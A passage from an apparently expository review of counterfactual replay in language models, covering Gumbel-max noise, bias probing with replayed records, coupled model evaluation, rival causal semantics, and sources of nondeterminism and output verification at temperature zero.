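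The story is one example, so Chatzi and colleagues also measured how close replayed texts stay to their originals. They took 2,000 questions from a collection of real chatbot conversations and had Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct answer them briefly. They then replaced one randomly chosen token in the first half of each answer and, separately, one in the second half, each time with another token the model might plausibly have written there. They generated the rest of each edited answer once with fresh noise and once with the original noise, and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions separating each new ending from the original, relative to its length.

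The replayed endings were closer to the originals for both models at every temperature tested, and also with top-k and top-p sampling, where stability isn't guaranteed. This confirms that the method behaves as its mathematics predicts, but not that the replayed ending is what would have happened, since there is no independent record to compare it with.

### Invented people with a different sex or race

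Chatzi and colleagues also used replay to look for bias. They asked both models three times, with different seeds, for the census records of 50 fictional people. Instead of 150 people, Llama produced 127 and Ministral 158. Removing those with an income of zero left 114 of Llama's. Each record listed ten attributes in a fixed order, with sex second, race fourth, and occupation, income and education at the end.

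They then changed a person's sex and replayed the rest of the record. In one version, everything after sex could change, including the occupation. In the other, they kept all attributes between sex and income fixed, which isolates the direct effect of sex on income. In both versions, most of Llama's men earned the same or less when changed to women, and most of its women earned the same or more when changed to men. The effect was moderate, and it varied more when the occupation could change. The original men and women had identical median incomes, so comparing the two groups would have missed the effect.

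Race also affected Ministral's records. Changing the race of Native American and Native Hawaiian people to any other raised their average education, while changing the race of Asian Americans lowered it. When Asian Americans were changed to Black, their jobs shifted from science and engineering towards the humanities.

These numbers are small, and the people are not independent, because they come from three lists per model, each written in one go. Averaged over all the noise that might have occurred, replayed records have exactly the same distribution as records generated afresh. An auditor who only wants the average effect of sex on income could therefore skip the replay and use fresh noise with a larger sample. The replay also pairs each invented woman with a male counterpart whose record came from the same random numbers.

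### When nobody kept the noise

Most texts come without any record of their noise. Ravfogel and colleagues work backwards from the text with a method called *hindsight Gumbel sampling*. It can't recover the actual noise, because many different values would have produced the same token, so it draws one of the possibilities at random with the right probabilities. Suppose we know only that the sampler drew A when the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4:

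1. Draw the winning sum from the standard Gumbel distribution, say 0.9. This distribution is the same whichever token won.
2. Draw B's sum from the Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log 0.4$, but allow only values below 0.9. Say this gives −0.3.
3. Subtract the log-probabilities from the sums. A's noise is 0.9 + 0.51 = 1.41, and B's is −0.3 + 0.92 = 0.62.

With a real vocabulary, the second step covers every token that was not chosen, and the procedure repeats for each position in the text. The altered model then generates a new text using this noise. If the new text is longer than the original, the extra positions use fresh noise.

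The result is itself random. If the edit changes the probabilities to 0.5 each, A stays in five cases out of six. By stability, any noise that gives A at even odds would also have given A at the original odds, so the fraction is 0.5/0.6. Someone who had recorded the noise as 0.2 and 0.5 would know that the answer is B. Someone with only the text knows only that A is five times as likely as B, and someone who draws fresh noise gets A half the time.

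Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether common ways of altering a model have side effects. One method, MEMIT, changes a fact the model has learned by adjusting a small part of its weights. They used it to make one version of GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI model, place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, and another place the koala's habitat in New Zealand instead of Australia. They also studied methods that steer a model's internal activity towards honesty or towards describing women instead of men, and the training that makes Llama 3 follow instructions.

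To test for side effects, they took the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences and had the original model continue them by up to 25 tokens. They then inferred the noise and replayed it in the altered model. Few of the sentences were related to the alteration, so a precise one should have left nearly all of them unchanged. The two MEMIT edits came closest, with a typical edit distance of 10–15%. For each of these edits, they print five randomly chosen examples, four of which are identical before and after. In the fifth example for the koala edit, a species' native range changes from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and northern Italy. The other methods changed the text more, and nearly all of their printed examples differ.

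Another test of the Louvre edit used 75 sentences in which the original model had mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. When these were replayed in the edited model, 54.6% placed the Louvre in Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. Other details changed too. In one original sentence, Bernard le Gendre founded the museum in Paris in 1308, while in the replayed version, Pope Hadrian founded it in Rome in 1108.

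The 45.4% probably overstates the edit's failure rate. The original sampler had drawn "Paris" in these sentences, and replay favours the original token, as A's five in six shows. With fresh noise, the edited model would presumably produce "Rome" more often. Three of the thirteen prompts also already contained the word "Paris". The Pope's appearance may be a consequence of the new location rather than separate damage, since a museum in Rome is more likely to have had a papal founder. Ravfogel and colleagues mention both possibilities and can't tell them apart from the sentences alone.

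### The same noise in two models

Replay can also help compare models. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, imagine two models that are secretly copies of each other. If each answers a test with its own random numbers, one may get a question right that the other gets wrong, and it can take many repetitions to see that they are equally good. If they use the same random numbers, they give identical answers from the start.

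The benefit extends to models that differ. Suppose one model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.7. With separate noise, one is right and the other wrong in 46% of trials. With shared noise, stability guarantees that the better model is right whenever the weaker one is, so they disagree in only 10% of trials. The average difference is 0.1 either way, but sharing the noise reduces its variance from 0.45 to 0.09, so a fifth as many trials give the same precision.

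The number of samples needed falls by less in real tests. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with one billion and three billion parameters on multiple-choice computer science questions, sharing the noise reduced the number of samples they needed by 40%. The reduction rose to 75% for very similar models and disappeared for very different ones. You can share the noise by running both models with the same seed, because PyTorch's standard sampler already uses the Gumbel-max method, but the models need the same vocabulary, since each noise value belongs to a particular token.

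More surprisingly, sharing the noise can change which model comes out on top. Many rankings rest on *win rates*, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct an example with three models and two questions, each of which has one better and one worse answer:

| Model | Chance of the better answer, question 1 | Chance of the better answer, question 2 | Win rate with separate noise | Win rate with shared noise |
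|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.1545 | 0.0525 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.15675 | 0.0225 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.16225 | 0.0300 |

The first model ranks last with separate noise and first with shared noise. The shared-noise ranking seems more sensible here, because the first model gives the better answer 70% of the time on average, compared with 69% and 69.5% for the others. With separate noise, a model wins some comparisons only because its rival had an unlucky draw.

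A similar but smaller effect appeared with real models. GPT-4o judged answers to 500 questions from chatbot users. With separate noise, an eight-billion-parameter Llama and a compressed version of it tied for first place, with win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared noise, the full model ranked first alone, with 36.7% to the compressed version's 35.6%.

### Text that no model wrote

Hindsight sampling can infer noise for any text, including text written by a human. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos et al., 2026) uses this to show students a better version of their own writing. The method treats a student's summary or essay as if a language model had sampled it and infers the noise. It then prompts the model for a version that deserves a different mark, and replays the noise so that the new version stays close to the student's. A setting $\beta$ multiplies the noise before the sampler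 adds it to the logits. The paper uses values of 0.1 and 0.05, so the noise affects the choice only between tokens with nearly equal logits.

On summaries by schoolchildren, replay raised similarity to the original from 0.324 to 0.391, on a scale where 1 means identical. The match between the intended mark and an automated judge's mark fell slightly, from 0.688 to 0.668. On longer essays by university students, similarity rose much more, from 0.224 to 0.477, but the match fell from 0.608 to 0.404.

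Four teachers also compared the replayed summaries with ones from a model that had only been told to make minimal edits. In 97 of 200 comparisons, they saw no difference in similarity to the student's summary. They judged the replayed version closer in 64 and the minimal-edit version closer in 39. They didn't find the replayed summaries significantly more useful overall.

The inferred noise alone holds little of the student's text. In a test with the full noise and an untrained model, similarity was 0.612 when the prompt also included the student's text and only 0.331 when it didn't. McNichols and colleagues caution that their rewrites are counterfactuals for a language model standing in for the student and don't show what the student would have written. Students plan, go back and revise, and they don't draw their words from a sampler.

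### When the same token means something else

*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) applies Gumbel-max replay to agents, which are language models that take actions instead of only writing text. After giving an agent an instruction, a user can ask what it would have done and reported if the instruction had been different. Answering also requires a model of how the agent's surroundings respond, because its actions change them.

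Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that replay is often the wrong tool for such questions. In their example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear in the woods and can choose 1 to face it, 2 to hide or 3 to run away. It chooses 2. Suppose we then ask what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 happens to mean facing the lion and 1 and 3 are the cautious choices. Replay makes the token "2" more likely because the sampler drew it before, so the agent becomes more likely to face the lion even though it chose to hide from the bear.

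Their alternative describes the original action by its meaning, here as cautious, and makes cautious actions more likely in the new situation. It needs only samples from the model, not its probabilities or its noise. In tests on adventure games, short biographies and online comments, it preserved the meaning of the original action better than Ravfogel and colleagues' method.

The answer depends, though, on how someone chooses to describe the agent's action. An agent that hid from a bear was cautious, but it also stayed where it was, and describing it that way could favour a different option against the lion. By design, the method also doesn't use the token the sampler drew, so it predicts what a similarly cautious agent would do. The token "2" and its noise do matter for the separate question of whether this particular draw would have led the agent to face the lion.

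## One observed answer under rival models of the sampler

A replayed story depends on the rule that turns sampling noise into tokens. Beckers shows how much this rule can matter with an example small enough to work through completely. It has a prompt X and an answer Y, each with two possible values, and a probability of each answer for each prompt.

Suppose a user asks a language model whether to lend a cousin money, and the model can only answer "yes" (Y = 1) or "no" (Y = 0). The probability of "yes" is 0.3 if the prompt includes the sentence "Please be cautious" (X = 1) and 0.5 if it doesn't (X = 0). The user included the sentence, and the model answered "yes". Would the answer have been "no" without that sentence?

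The probabilities are equally compatible with the model answering "yes" or "no" had the warning been removed. This is true even though the model answered "yes" with the warning present, and removing it would have made "yes" more likely.

### Two noise models with the same probabilities

A structural causal model needs a noise variable U that, together with the prompt, determines the answer. With two prompts and two answers, each value of U assigns answers to the prompts in one of four ways. The table lists these four assignments and two probability distributions over them.

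| Noise | Answer with the warning | Answer without it | Probability in model A | Probability in model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | yes | no | 0.3 | 0 |
| U = 1 | no | yes | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| U = 2 | no | no | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| U = 3 | yes | yes | 0 | 0.3 |

Both models give "yes" a probability of 0.3 with the warning (the first row plus the last) and 0.5 without it (the second row plus the last). Since we saw "yes" with the warning, the noise must have been 0 or 3. It can only have been 0 in model A and 3 in model B, so without the warning the answer would certainly have been "no" in model A and "yes" in model B.

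Both models are plausible, because the sampler that lays the answers along a line from 0 to 1 can produce either one, depending on their order. If "yes" always comes first, it covers 0 to 0.3 with the warning and 0 to 0.5 without it. Every random number that gives "yes" with the warning then also gives "yes" without it, as in model B. If the software instead puts the most probable answer first, and "yes" first in a tie, then "yes" covers 0.7 to 1 with the warning and 0 to 0.5 without it. Every random number that gives "yes" with the warning then gives "no" without it, as in model A.

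There are also infinitely many models in between. Let $t$ be the probability of the noise value that gives "yes" either way. The other three probabilities must then be $0.3-t$, $0.5-t$ and $0.2+t$, so $t$ can be anything from 0 to 0.3. The probability that our user would have got "no" without the warning is

$$\frac{0.3-t}{0.3}$$

which takes every value between 0 and 1. More runs won't narrow this down, because each run uses only one of the two prompts. A million runs would tell us more precisely that the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5, which we already knew.

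Output probabilities therefore generally don't determine what would have happened on one occasion, but they can limit it. If the probability of "yes" were 0.9 in the actual case and 0.95 in the hypothetical one, at least 85% of the noise would have to give "yes" in both, and the chance that an actual "yes" would have been a "no" would be at most 5.6%. The problem is worst when chance strongly influenced the answer, which is also when people are most likely to wonder what would have happened.

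*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a general version of this result for models that predict what follows from an action. If a rule turns noise into outcomes, shuffling the noise separately for each input, in a way that preserves its distribution, leaves all predictions the same but can change the counterfactuals. In our example, replacing the random number $u$ by $1-u$ whenever the warning is absent turns the line sampler with "yes" first from model B into model A. "Yes" keeps its probability of 0.5 because $1-u$ is also a uniform random number.

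The mistake can be large even when the model fits the data well. In *Probabilistic Counterfactual Inference for Discrete Outcomes in Gaussian-Process Causal Models*, Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026) generated artificial data from systems with known counterfactuals. Some outcomes had a natural order, like the risk tiers banks assign to borrowers. For these outcomes, Gumbel noise, which ignores the order, produced counterfactual errors about three times as large as noise that accounted for it, although both versions fitted the data about equally well. With more data, the estimated probabilities approached the truth, but the counterfactual errors levelled off.

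### Taking the sampler literally

Somebody wrote the language model's sampler, so we could look up which noise model is true of it, as we can't for the borrowers in a bank's data. *Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) describes a language model as a deterministic function of the prompt and a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Knowing the random number behind our user's "yes" would then settle the question.

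Beckers calls this the literal interpretation and argues that it isn't what people mean when they ask such questions. Suppose a sampler uses the time of execution as its seed, and somebody runs a prompt on Tuesday, then asks what a different prompt would have produced. On the literal interpretation, the answer may change completely if we add "and if it had been Wednesday", although nobody thinks the day is relevant. Theorists of probabilistic programs usually avoid this problem by treating a random draw as a basic operation and ignoring how the machine carries it out. Beckers wants to do the same for language models.

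The example shows that literal counterfactuals are fragile, but not that they are false. An engineer who replays Tuesday's run with one sentence removed has good reason to keep Tuesday's seed. Her result applies to that installation, and it may no longer hold after a software update that changes the order of the tokens.

### Treating the draw as truly random

Beckers prefers the idealized interpretation, in which the sampler's draw is a genuine chance event. He represents the draw with a *nondeterministic causal model*, which gives each variable a probability distribution conditional on its causes, without adding a noise variable.

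In such a model, our user's "yes" tells us only that this prompt led to "yes" on this occasion. If the prompt had been the same, the answer would have been "yes" too. For any other prompt, we learn nothing new and use the probabilities the model had all along:

$$P^*(Y^*=y^* \mid X=x,\, Y=y,\, X^*=x^*) = P(Y=y^* \mid X=x^*)$$

The stars mark what would have happened. Beckers calls this rule the *simple semantics*. Without the warning, the probability of "no" is 0.5, so there is a 50% chance that our user would have got "no".

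For a one-word answer, this follows from how Beckers defines counterfactuals in these models. His theorem shows that it also holds for longer texts, which is less obvious because some of the original draws might have carried over. Under his definition, a chance event keeps its result if its causes stay the same. If you bet on tails and the coin lands heads, you would have won had you bet on heads, because your bet isn't one of the causes of the toss. But a language model computes each token's probabilities from all the text before it, including the prompt. Any change to the prompt therefore changes the causes of every token in the reply, so none of the draws carries over.

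The theorem relies on this feature of language models, so it doesn't extend to systems in which each state depends only on the previous one, which is how researchers often describe games and medical treatments. Beckers also cautions that counterfactuals and ordinary outputs mean different things, even though their probabilities are the same.

Under the simple semantics, an identical prompt would certainly have produced the same long reply. Oddly, adding a comma that barely changed the probabilities would have made the chance of that reply as tiny as it was before the first run. Replaying the changed prompt with the original noise would probably have returned the same text. Beckers could answer that if the draws are truly random, there is no fact about how they would have turned out with the comma. That answer is consistent, but the replay is probably more helpful to someone asking what difference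 a comma made to a particular letter.

A result of 0.5 does not require true randomness either. A deterministic model in which each prompt has its own independent noise gives the same result, with $t = 0.15$. The simple semantics has the practical advantage of needing no access to the sampler, although estimating the probabilities from repeated runs works well only when there are few possible answers.

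### Does stability get in the way of explanation?

Under Gumbel-max sampling, a third model, our user's "yes" would still have been "yes" without the warning, as in model B. Gumbel-max sampling is counterfactually stable, so an edit can't replace the original answer with one whose probability was multiplied by a smaller factor. Removing the warning multiplies the probability of "yes" by 1.67 and that of "no" by 0.71, so the answer can't change to "no". By Sinnott and colleagues' formula for two possible answers, an observed answer whose probability changes from $p$ to $p'$ stays the same with probability $\min(p,p')/p$, which equals one here.

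Beckers thinks this preference for the original answer is harmful when we want a *counterfactual explanation*, which names a small change to the input that would have changed the output substantially. For example, a bank might tell a customer that it would have approved her loan if she had earned a little more. A method for computing counterfactuals that favours outputs close to the original makes such changes unnecessarily hard to find.

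Suppose instead that the user had left out the warning, received "yes", and wondered if a warning would have prevented it. The simple semantics gives a 70% chance that it would have. With Gumbel-max noise, "yes" would still be the answer with probability 0.3/0.5, or 60%, so the chance that the warning would have prevented it is only 40%.

However, much of the 70% is due to chance. Fresh runs without the warning give "no" half the time, so the warning adds only 20 percentage points. The simple semantics obscures this comparison because it implies that an unchanged prompt would have produced the same answer.

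This can be quite misleading in the original case, where the warning made "yes" less likely. Fresh runs with the warning give "no" 70% of the time, but removing it seems to give a 50% chance of turning "yes" into "no", which sounds as if the warning had helped to produce the "yes". The stable verdict, that "yes" would have remained, fits the warning's actual effect better.

Beckers also sketches a rule for finding explanations, which he plans to implement in future work. Under this rule, a new answer counts only if it differs enough from the original, relative to the size of the change in the prompt, and is at least as probable under the new prompt as the original answer was under the old one. If "yes" and "no" differ enough, removing the warning would count as explaining "yes", because the probability of "no" without the warning (0.5) is higher than that of "yes" with it (0.3). The rule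 would therefore also need a comparison with fresh runs of the original prompt.

### Why Gumbel noise?

Beckers agrees that sharing noise is useful for some purposes, such as comparing two models with fewer samples. Ravfogel and colleagues replay a sentence in an edited model and call the old and new sentences a *minimal pair*, meaning that the processes that produced them differ only in the edit.

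This is a good reason to share some noise, but the line sampler's random numbers would also produce minimal pairs, and possibly different ones. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that the probabilities don't determine the choice of Gumbel noise, and they justify it by precedent. In 1927, Louis Thurstone modelled choice by giving each option a fixed appeal plus a random fluctuation and selecting the option with the highest total. Researchers have long used this model to infer preferences from comparisons between pairs of options. For a language model, it leads to Gumbel noise because the selections have to follow the softmax probabilities.

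The precedent is not very strong, because a person's liking for an option may fluctuate from moment to moment, while a sampler that lays tokens along a line has no such fluctuation. But where the software already uses Gumbel-max sampling, as PyTorch's standard sampler does, the precedent is unnecessary because the noise model correctly describes the system.

Stability doesn't single out Gumbel noise either. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019), Oberst and Sontag presented the Gumbel-max model as one model that satisfies the condition, and left open whether others do. In *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (2022), Haugh and Singal found that other models also satisfy it.

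Beckers uses an example from Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti to show what the Gumbel-max model adds. The possible answers are "yes", "maybe" and "no", with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the sampler draws "maybe". A different prompt would have made "maybe" impossible and given "yes" a probability of 0.4 and "no" 0.6. Stability allows either of these answers. The simple semantics leaves their probabilities at 0.4 and 0.6, but the Gumbel-max model shifts them to 0.35 and 0.65. Beckers objects that nothing we observed justifies the shift.

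Haugh and Singal also question whether stability is a sensible requirement. In their example, a patient's outcome can be "bad", "better" or "best", with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. A patient goes untreated and has the outcome "better". If doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse off, the outcome couldn't have been "bad" with treatment. But stability allows "bad", because treatment lowers the probability of "better" by a third and leaves that of "bad" unchanged.

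We can work out what the different approaches imply for this patient under treatment:

| Approach | bad | better | best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max noise | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| One random number on a line ordered from bad to best | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Simple semantics | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The simple semantics does worst because it leaves out how the patient actually fared. Only the second approach is consistent with what the doctors know, but Beckers doesn't recommend it for every system. He proposes adding a *selection function*, which excludes certain outcomes and rescales the probabilities of the rest. It could exclude "bad" here, and it can also enforce stability without noise variables.

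Haugh and Singal compute the lowest and highest values that a counterfactual probability can take across all noise models that fit the known probabilities, instead of choosing a single model. They apply this method to a court case about a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans. The court wants to know how likely it is that the scans would have saved her. If there are good reasons to assume stability, or to assume that earlier treatment never does harm, adding these assumptions to the calculation may narrow the range. For our user's "yes", the counterfactual probability of "no" can be anywhere from 0 to 100% without assumptions, and is exactly zero if we assume stability.

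### Keeping the meaning of an action

All these approaches treat an answer as a token or a fixed category. Pona and colleagues used their bear and lion example to argue that this goes wrong for agents that pick from numbered options, because replay favours the old number whatever option it now refers to. Replay is also undefined if the new situation offers more options than the old one, because the extra options have no noise to reuse.

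Their *abstract counterfactuals* attach the noise to a label for the action's meaning instead:

1. Label the observed action, for example as cautious, and infer the noise behind the label.
2. Use this noise to compute the probability of each label in the new situation.
3. Divide each label's probability among the actions that fit it, in proportion to how often the agent would normally choose them.

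Suppose an agent facing the lion would normally choose option 1 with probability 0.2, option 2 with 0.5 and option 3 with 0.3, and that only option 2 is bold. If the second step raises the probability of caution from 0.5 to 0.9, options 1 and 3 rise to 0.36 and 0.54, and option 2 drops to 0.1.

Pona and colleagues tested the method on 250 short biographies written by GPT2-XL, steering the model from describing men towards describing women. The most probable profession in the counterfactual biographies differed from the original in 4% of cases, compared with 40% for token-level replay. When another language model chose the labels, the figures were 12% and 38%. These results show that the method preserves what it is designed to preserve, but not that the professions *would* have stayed the same. If the steering does change which jobs the model writes about, keeping them fixed could hide a side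 effect that Ravfogel and colleagues wanted to find.

Abstract counterfactuals also have the problem described at the start of this section. If the label is either "cautious" or "bold", its noise can act in the same four ways as in the toy model, and somebody still has to decide how probable each one is.

### Which question each approach answers

The approaches disagree about our user's "yes" partly because they answer different questions:

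| Question | Approach | Chance of "no" without the warning |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model tend to answer without the warning? | simple semantics | 50% |
| What would this software have returned with the same random numbers? | literal reading | 0 or 100%, depending on the sampler |
| What would have come out if answers change only when their probabilities force them to? | stability | 0 |
| What do the probabilities alone imply about this occasion? | bounds | anything from 0 to 100% |
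| Would the agent have done something with the same meaning? | abstract counterfactuals | depends on the labels and their noise |

Someone who uses a commercial model can answer the first question by running the prompt many times without the warning, but she usually can't answer the second. If she also runs the prompt many times with the warning, she will find that removing it raises the share of "yes" from 30% to 50%. She then knows how the warning affects answers in general, but not whether it affected the one she got.

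## One prompt run a thousand times at temperature zero

At temperature zero there is no sampling noise, so a prompt should always produce the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature zero, and letting each answer run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one came up only 78 times.

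All the answers are identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continue with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", both of which are true. Those eight answers can account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so most of the variety arises later in the text.

If someone had received one of the eight and asked why it said "New York City", nobody could have blamed a random draw.

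### How other people's requests change an answer

Computers keep a limited number of significant digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In Python, (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) gives 0.1, where 1e20 is a one followed by twenty zeros. In the first version, rounding removes the 0.1 because it is so small relative to 1e20.

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it goes from left to right, rounding removes each 4 and the total is 1000. If it adds the first two numbers and the last two separately, it gets 1000 and 8, which make 1008, or 1010 after rounding.

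A network computes its logits from a huge number of such sums. The server normally processes many users' requests together in a *batch*. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can compute whole sums. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then combine the parts. In the example, our request would get 1000 on a busy server and 1010 on a quiet one.

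The difference in the logits is usually far too small to change the output, because the leading token is well ahead. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where it does change the output. After "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and", a model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. Adding the numbers in a slightly different order can put "butter" ahead, and the model then chooses it instead.

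So the whole chain looks like this:

1. Other people's traffic determines the size of the batch.
2. The size of the batch determines how the software divides up the sums.
3. The division determines the order of addition, and with it the rounding.
4. If two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding decides which one comes first.
5. The network computes everything after that from a different text.

The other users' wording normally has no influence on the answer. (There may be exceptions in models that send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, because other requests can compete for the same parts.)

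The answers can differ because the server processes a prompt in a batch with other requests, and the batch can change from run to run. Multiplying one row of a matrix on its own can give a different result from multiplying it together with 2,047 other rows. A server that received exactly the same requests in the same batches would repeat its answers, but an individual user can't arrange that, and would have the same problem if the server used ordinary processors. People often attribute the differences to the GPU's many concurrent threads, which may finish in a different order each time and so add their results in a different order. Some GPU programs do work this way, but Thinking Machines Lab points out that generating text with a language model typically involves no operation whose result depends on which thread finishes first. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives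 results identical to the last bit.

The split of 992 to eight therefore shows how often rounding put each phrase ahead, not the probability the model assigned to it. If the two phrases were nearly tied and nothing else was likely, sampling at temperature 1 would have produced "New York City" in about half of the runs.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, measured how server load alone changes a model's output. They sent 1,319 school maths problems to a server at temperature zero, under three levels of load. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters changed its text on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers were 484 and 16. The Qwen3 model's overall accuracy barely reflected these changes, staying between 93.7% and 94.0%. The effect may be larger elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues cite research in which accuracy at temperature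 zero varied by double-digit percentages between runs.

### Fixing the order of addition

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the *kernels*, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, so that they add up a request's numbers in the same order whatever batch the request is in. This property is called *batch invariance*. For matrix multiplication, using one configuration for all batch sizes was enough, but it reduced speed by about 20%.

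Attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones, was harder because its sums grow with the text. Standard software might split 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250 to keep four cores busy, and into a different number of parts at other times. The new version always uses parts of 256 tokens, which here gives three full parts and one of 232, so the boundaries stay in the same places.

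With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. This is the best evidence that the diagnosis was right, at least for this prompt and model. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel.

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open programs for serving language models, have since added deterministic modes that follow this approach. They are slow. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needs determinism can cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this may be why people mostly use such modes for debugging and verification. Xin and colleagues found that the two modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings.

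Much of this overhead seems avoidable. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but outputs can still change because the software picks a different kernel when the batch changes. Xin and colleagues hold constant the few values that determine this choice, which brings the time per token down to 1.04–1.17 times the standard. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the batch shape constant, with an overhead of 5.4–6.9%, and *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a repeatable shape. *Vosti* (2026) describes a system with formal proofs that batching can't change a request's logits.

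A deterministic mode may still not make every output repeatable. SGLang's deterministic mode gave repeatable results for seeded sampling when every request in the batch was sampling with a temperature. The results changed in all 20 tests where one of the other requests used greedy decoding or top-p.

### What to record, and what customers can get

Xin and colleagues write an output as a function of everything that can affect it. With one letter changed to avoid confusion with temperature, the formula is

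$$y = F(x, s;\, M, D, K;\, B)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $s$ the seed, $M$ the model's code and weights, $D$ the software and hardware, $K$ the fixed kernel settings and $B$ the state of the batch. A system is batch-invariant if $F$ gives the same output for every $B$. Otherwise, an exact replay requires $B$ as well.

| What to record | Can a customer of a commercial service get it? |
|---|---|
| The full prompt, token by token | Their own messages, but not any hidden instructions the company adds |
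| The model's weights and code | No, usually only the model's name |
| The sampling settings and the seed | Sometimes |
| The software version, type of GPU and number of GPUs | No, at most a code that changes when the configuration does |
| The kernel settings | No |
| The batch at every step, unless the system is batch-invariant | No |
| The output, to check the replay against | Yes |

The seed is most useful if every request has its own. According to *Break Step* (2026), vLLM gives each seeded request its own random number generator but draws the numbers for all unseeded requests in a single call. Replaying an unseeded request would presumably require the state of the shared generator and the request's place in the batch.

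Customers can't set the temperature of Claude Opus 4.7, and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5 didn't accept the setting either in the tests for *Audit Without Verification* (2026). *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) reports that a model didn't support a seed and that the companies didn't reveal which hardware they used.

Saving the probabilities is often more helpful. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page describes an interface that can return the log-probabilities of up to 20 likely tokens at each position, although support differs between models. For the Feynman answer, these would have shown directly whether "Queens" and "New" were nearly tied. It's best to request them with the answer, because *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that log-probabilities also vary between identical requests.

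Some logs are only meant to record what happened in a run. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) stores the model, temperature and seed, along with a hash of each prompt and response. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it would change if anyone later altered the text. These records show what the tool sent and received, but the paper explicitly does not promise that the model would give the same response again.

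### Checking an answer against its log

Exact replay makes it possible to check whether an output came from the stated model. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an operator runs the model on a fixed type of GPU, signs and encrypts the request and the response, and publishes the encrypted log. Anyone can demand a rerun within a set period, and the output passes if every byte matches. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the matrix multiplications of several NVIDIA GPUs exactly on an ordinary processor, so an auditor might not need the same GPU.

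If the hardware or software differs and the bits don't match, there is a statistical alternative. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, feed the recorded text back into a trusted copy of the model and compute the logits at every position. They add the Gumbel noise that the seed produces and look at which token should have won. If the recorded token is $t^*$ and the checker's winner is $\hat t$, the score for that position is

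$$\delta = (\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

where $\ell$ stands for the logits, $g$ for the noise and $T$ for the temperature. The score is zero if the two tokens agree. If the checker's totals are 3.02 for "eggs" and 3.01 for a recorded "butter", the score of 0.01 looks like harmless rounding. A score of 4 would suggest a different model, seed or setting.

More than 98% of tokens matched in tests with honest providers. That rate is high enough for checking a text position by position, but too low for reliably regenerating it from scratch. If each token has a 98% chance of matching and mismatches are independent, a 100-token text would come out identical only 13% of the time.

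The method is weak on a single short answer. It needed about 300 tokens to detect that a provider had compressed the model's weights to four bits, and between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect subtler changes. Over 95% of tokens often match even when the configuration is slightly wrong. A match is also weak evidence about the seed when the model was nearly certain of the token.

Other checks test the service instead of the individual output. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) sends the same prompts to a service many times and compares the frequency of each kind of answer to the probabilities from a trusted reference. This can reveal that a company is serving the wrong model today, but it can't authenticate an answer from last month. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) announce a watermark for text from several Claude models, starting 3 November 2026. A watermark might help identify where a text came from,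 but it doesn't let anyone replay the text.

### Are identical outputs the right goal?

Joshi and colleagues think the pursuit of identical outputs is a mistake. They distinguish three goals:

- *Bitwise determinism* means that the same request gives exactly the same output under any load.
- *Distributional reproducibility* means that the frequencies of different outputs stay the same across seeds, hardware and batches.
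- *Semantic stability* means that the meaning or the practical result stays the same, even if the wording varies.

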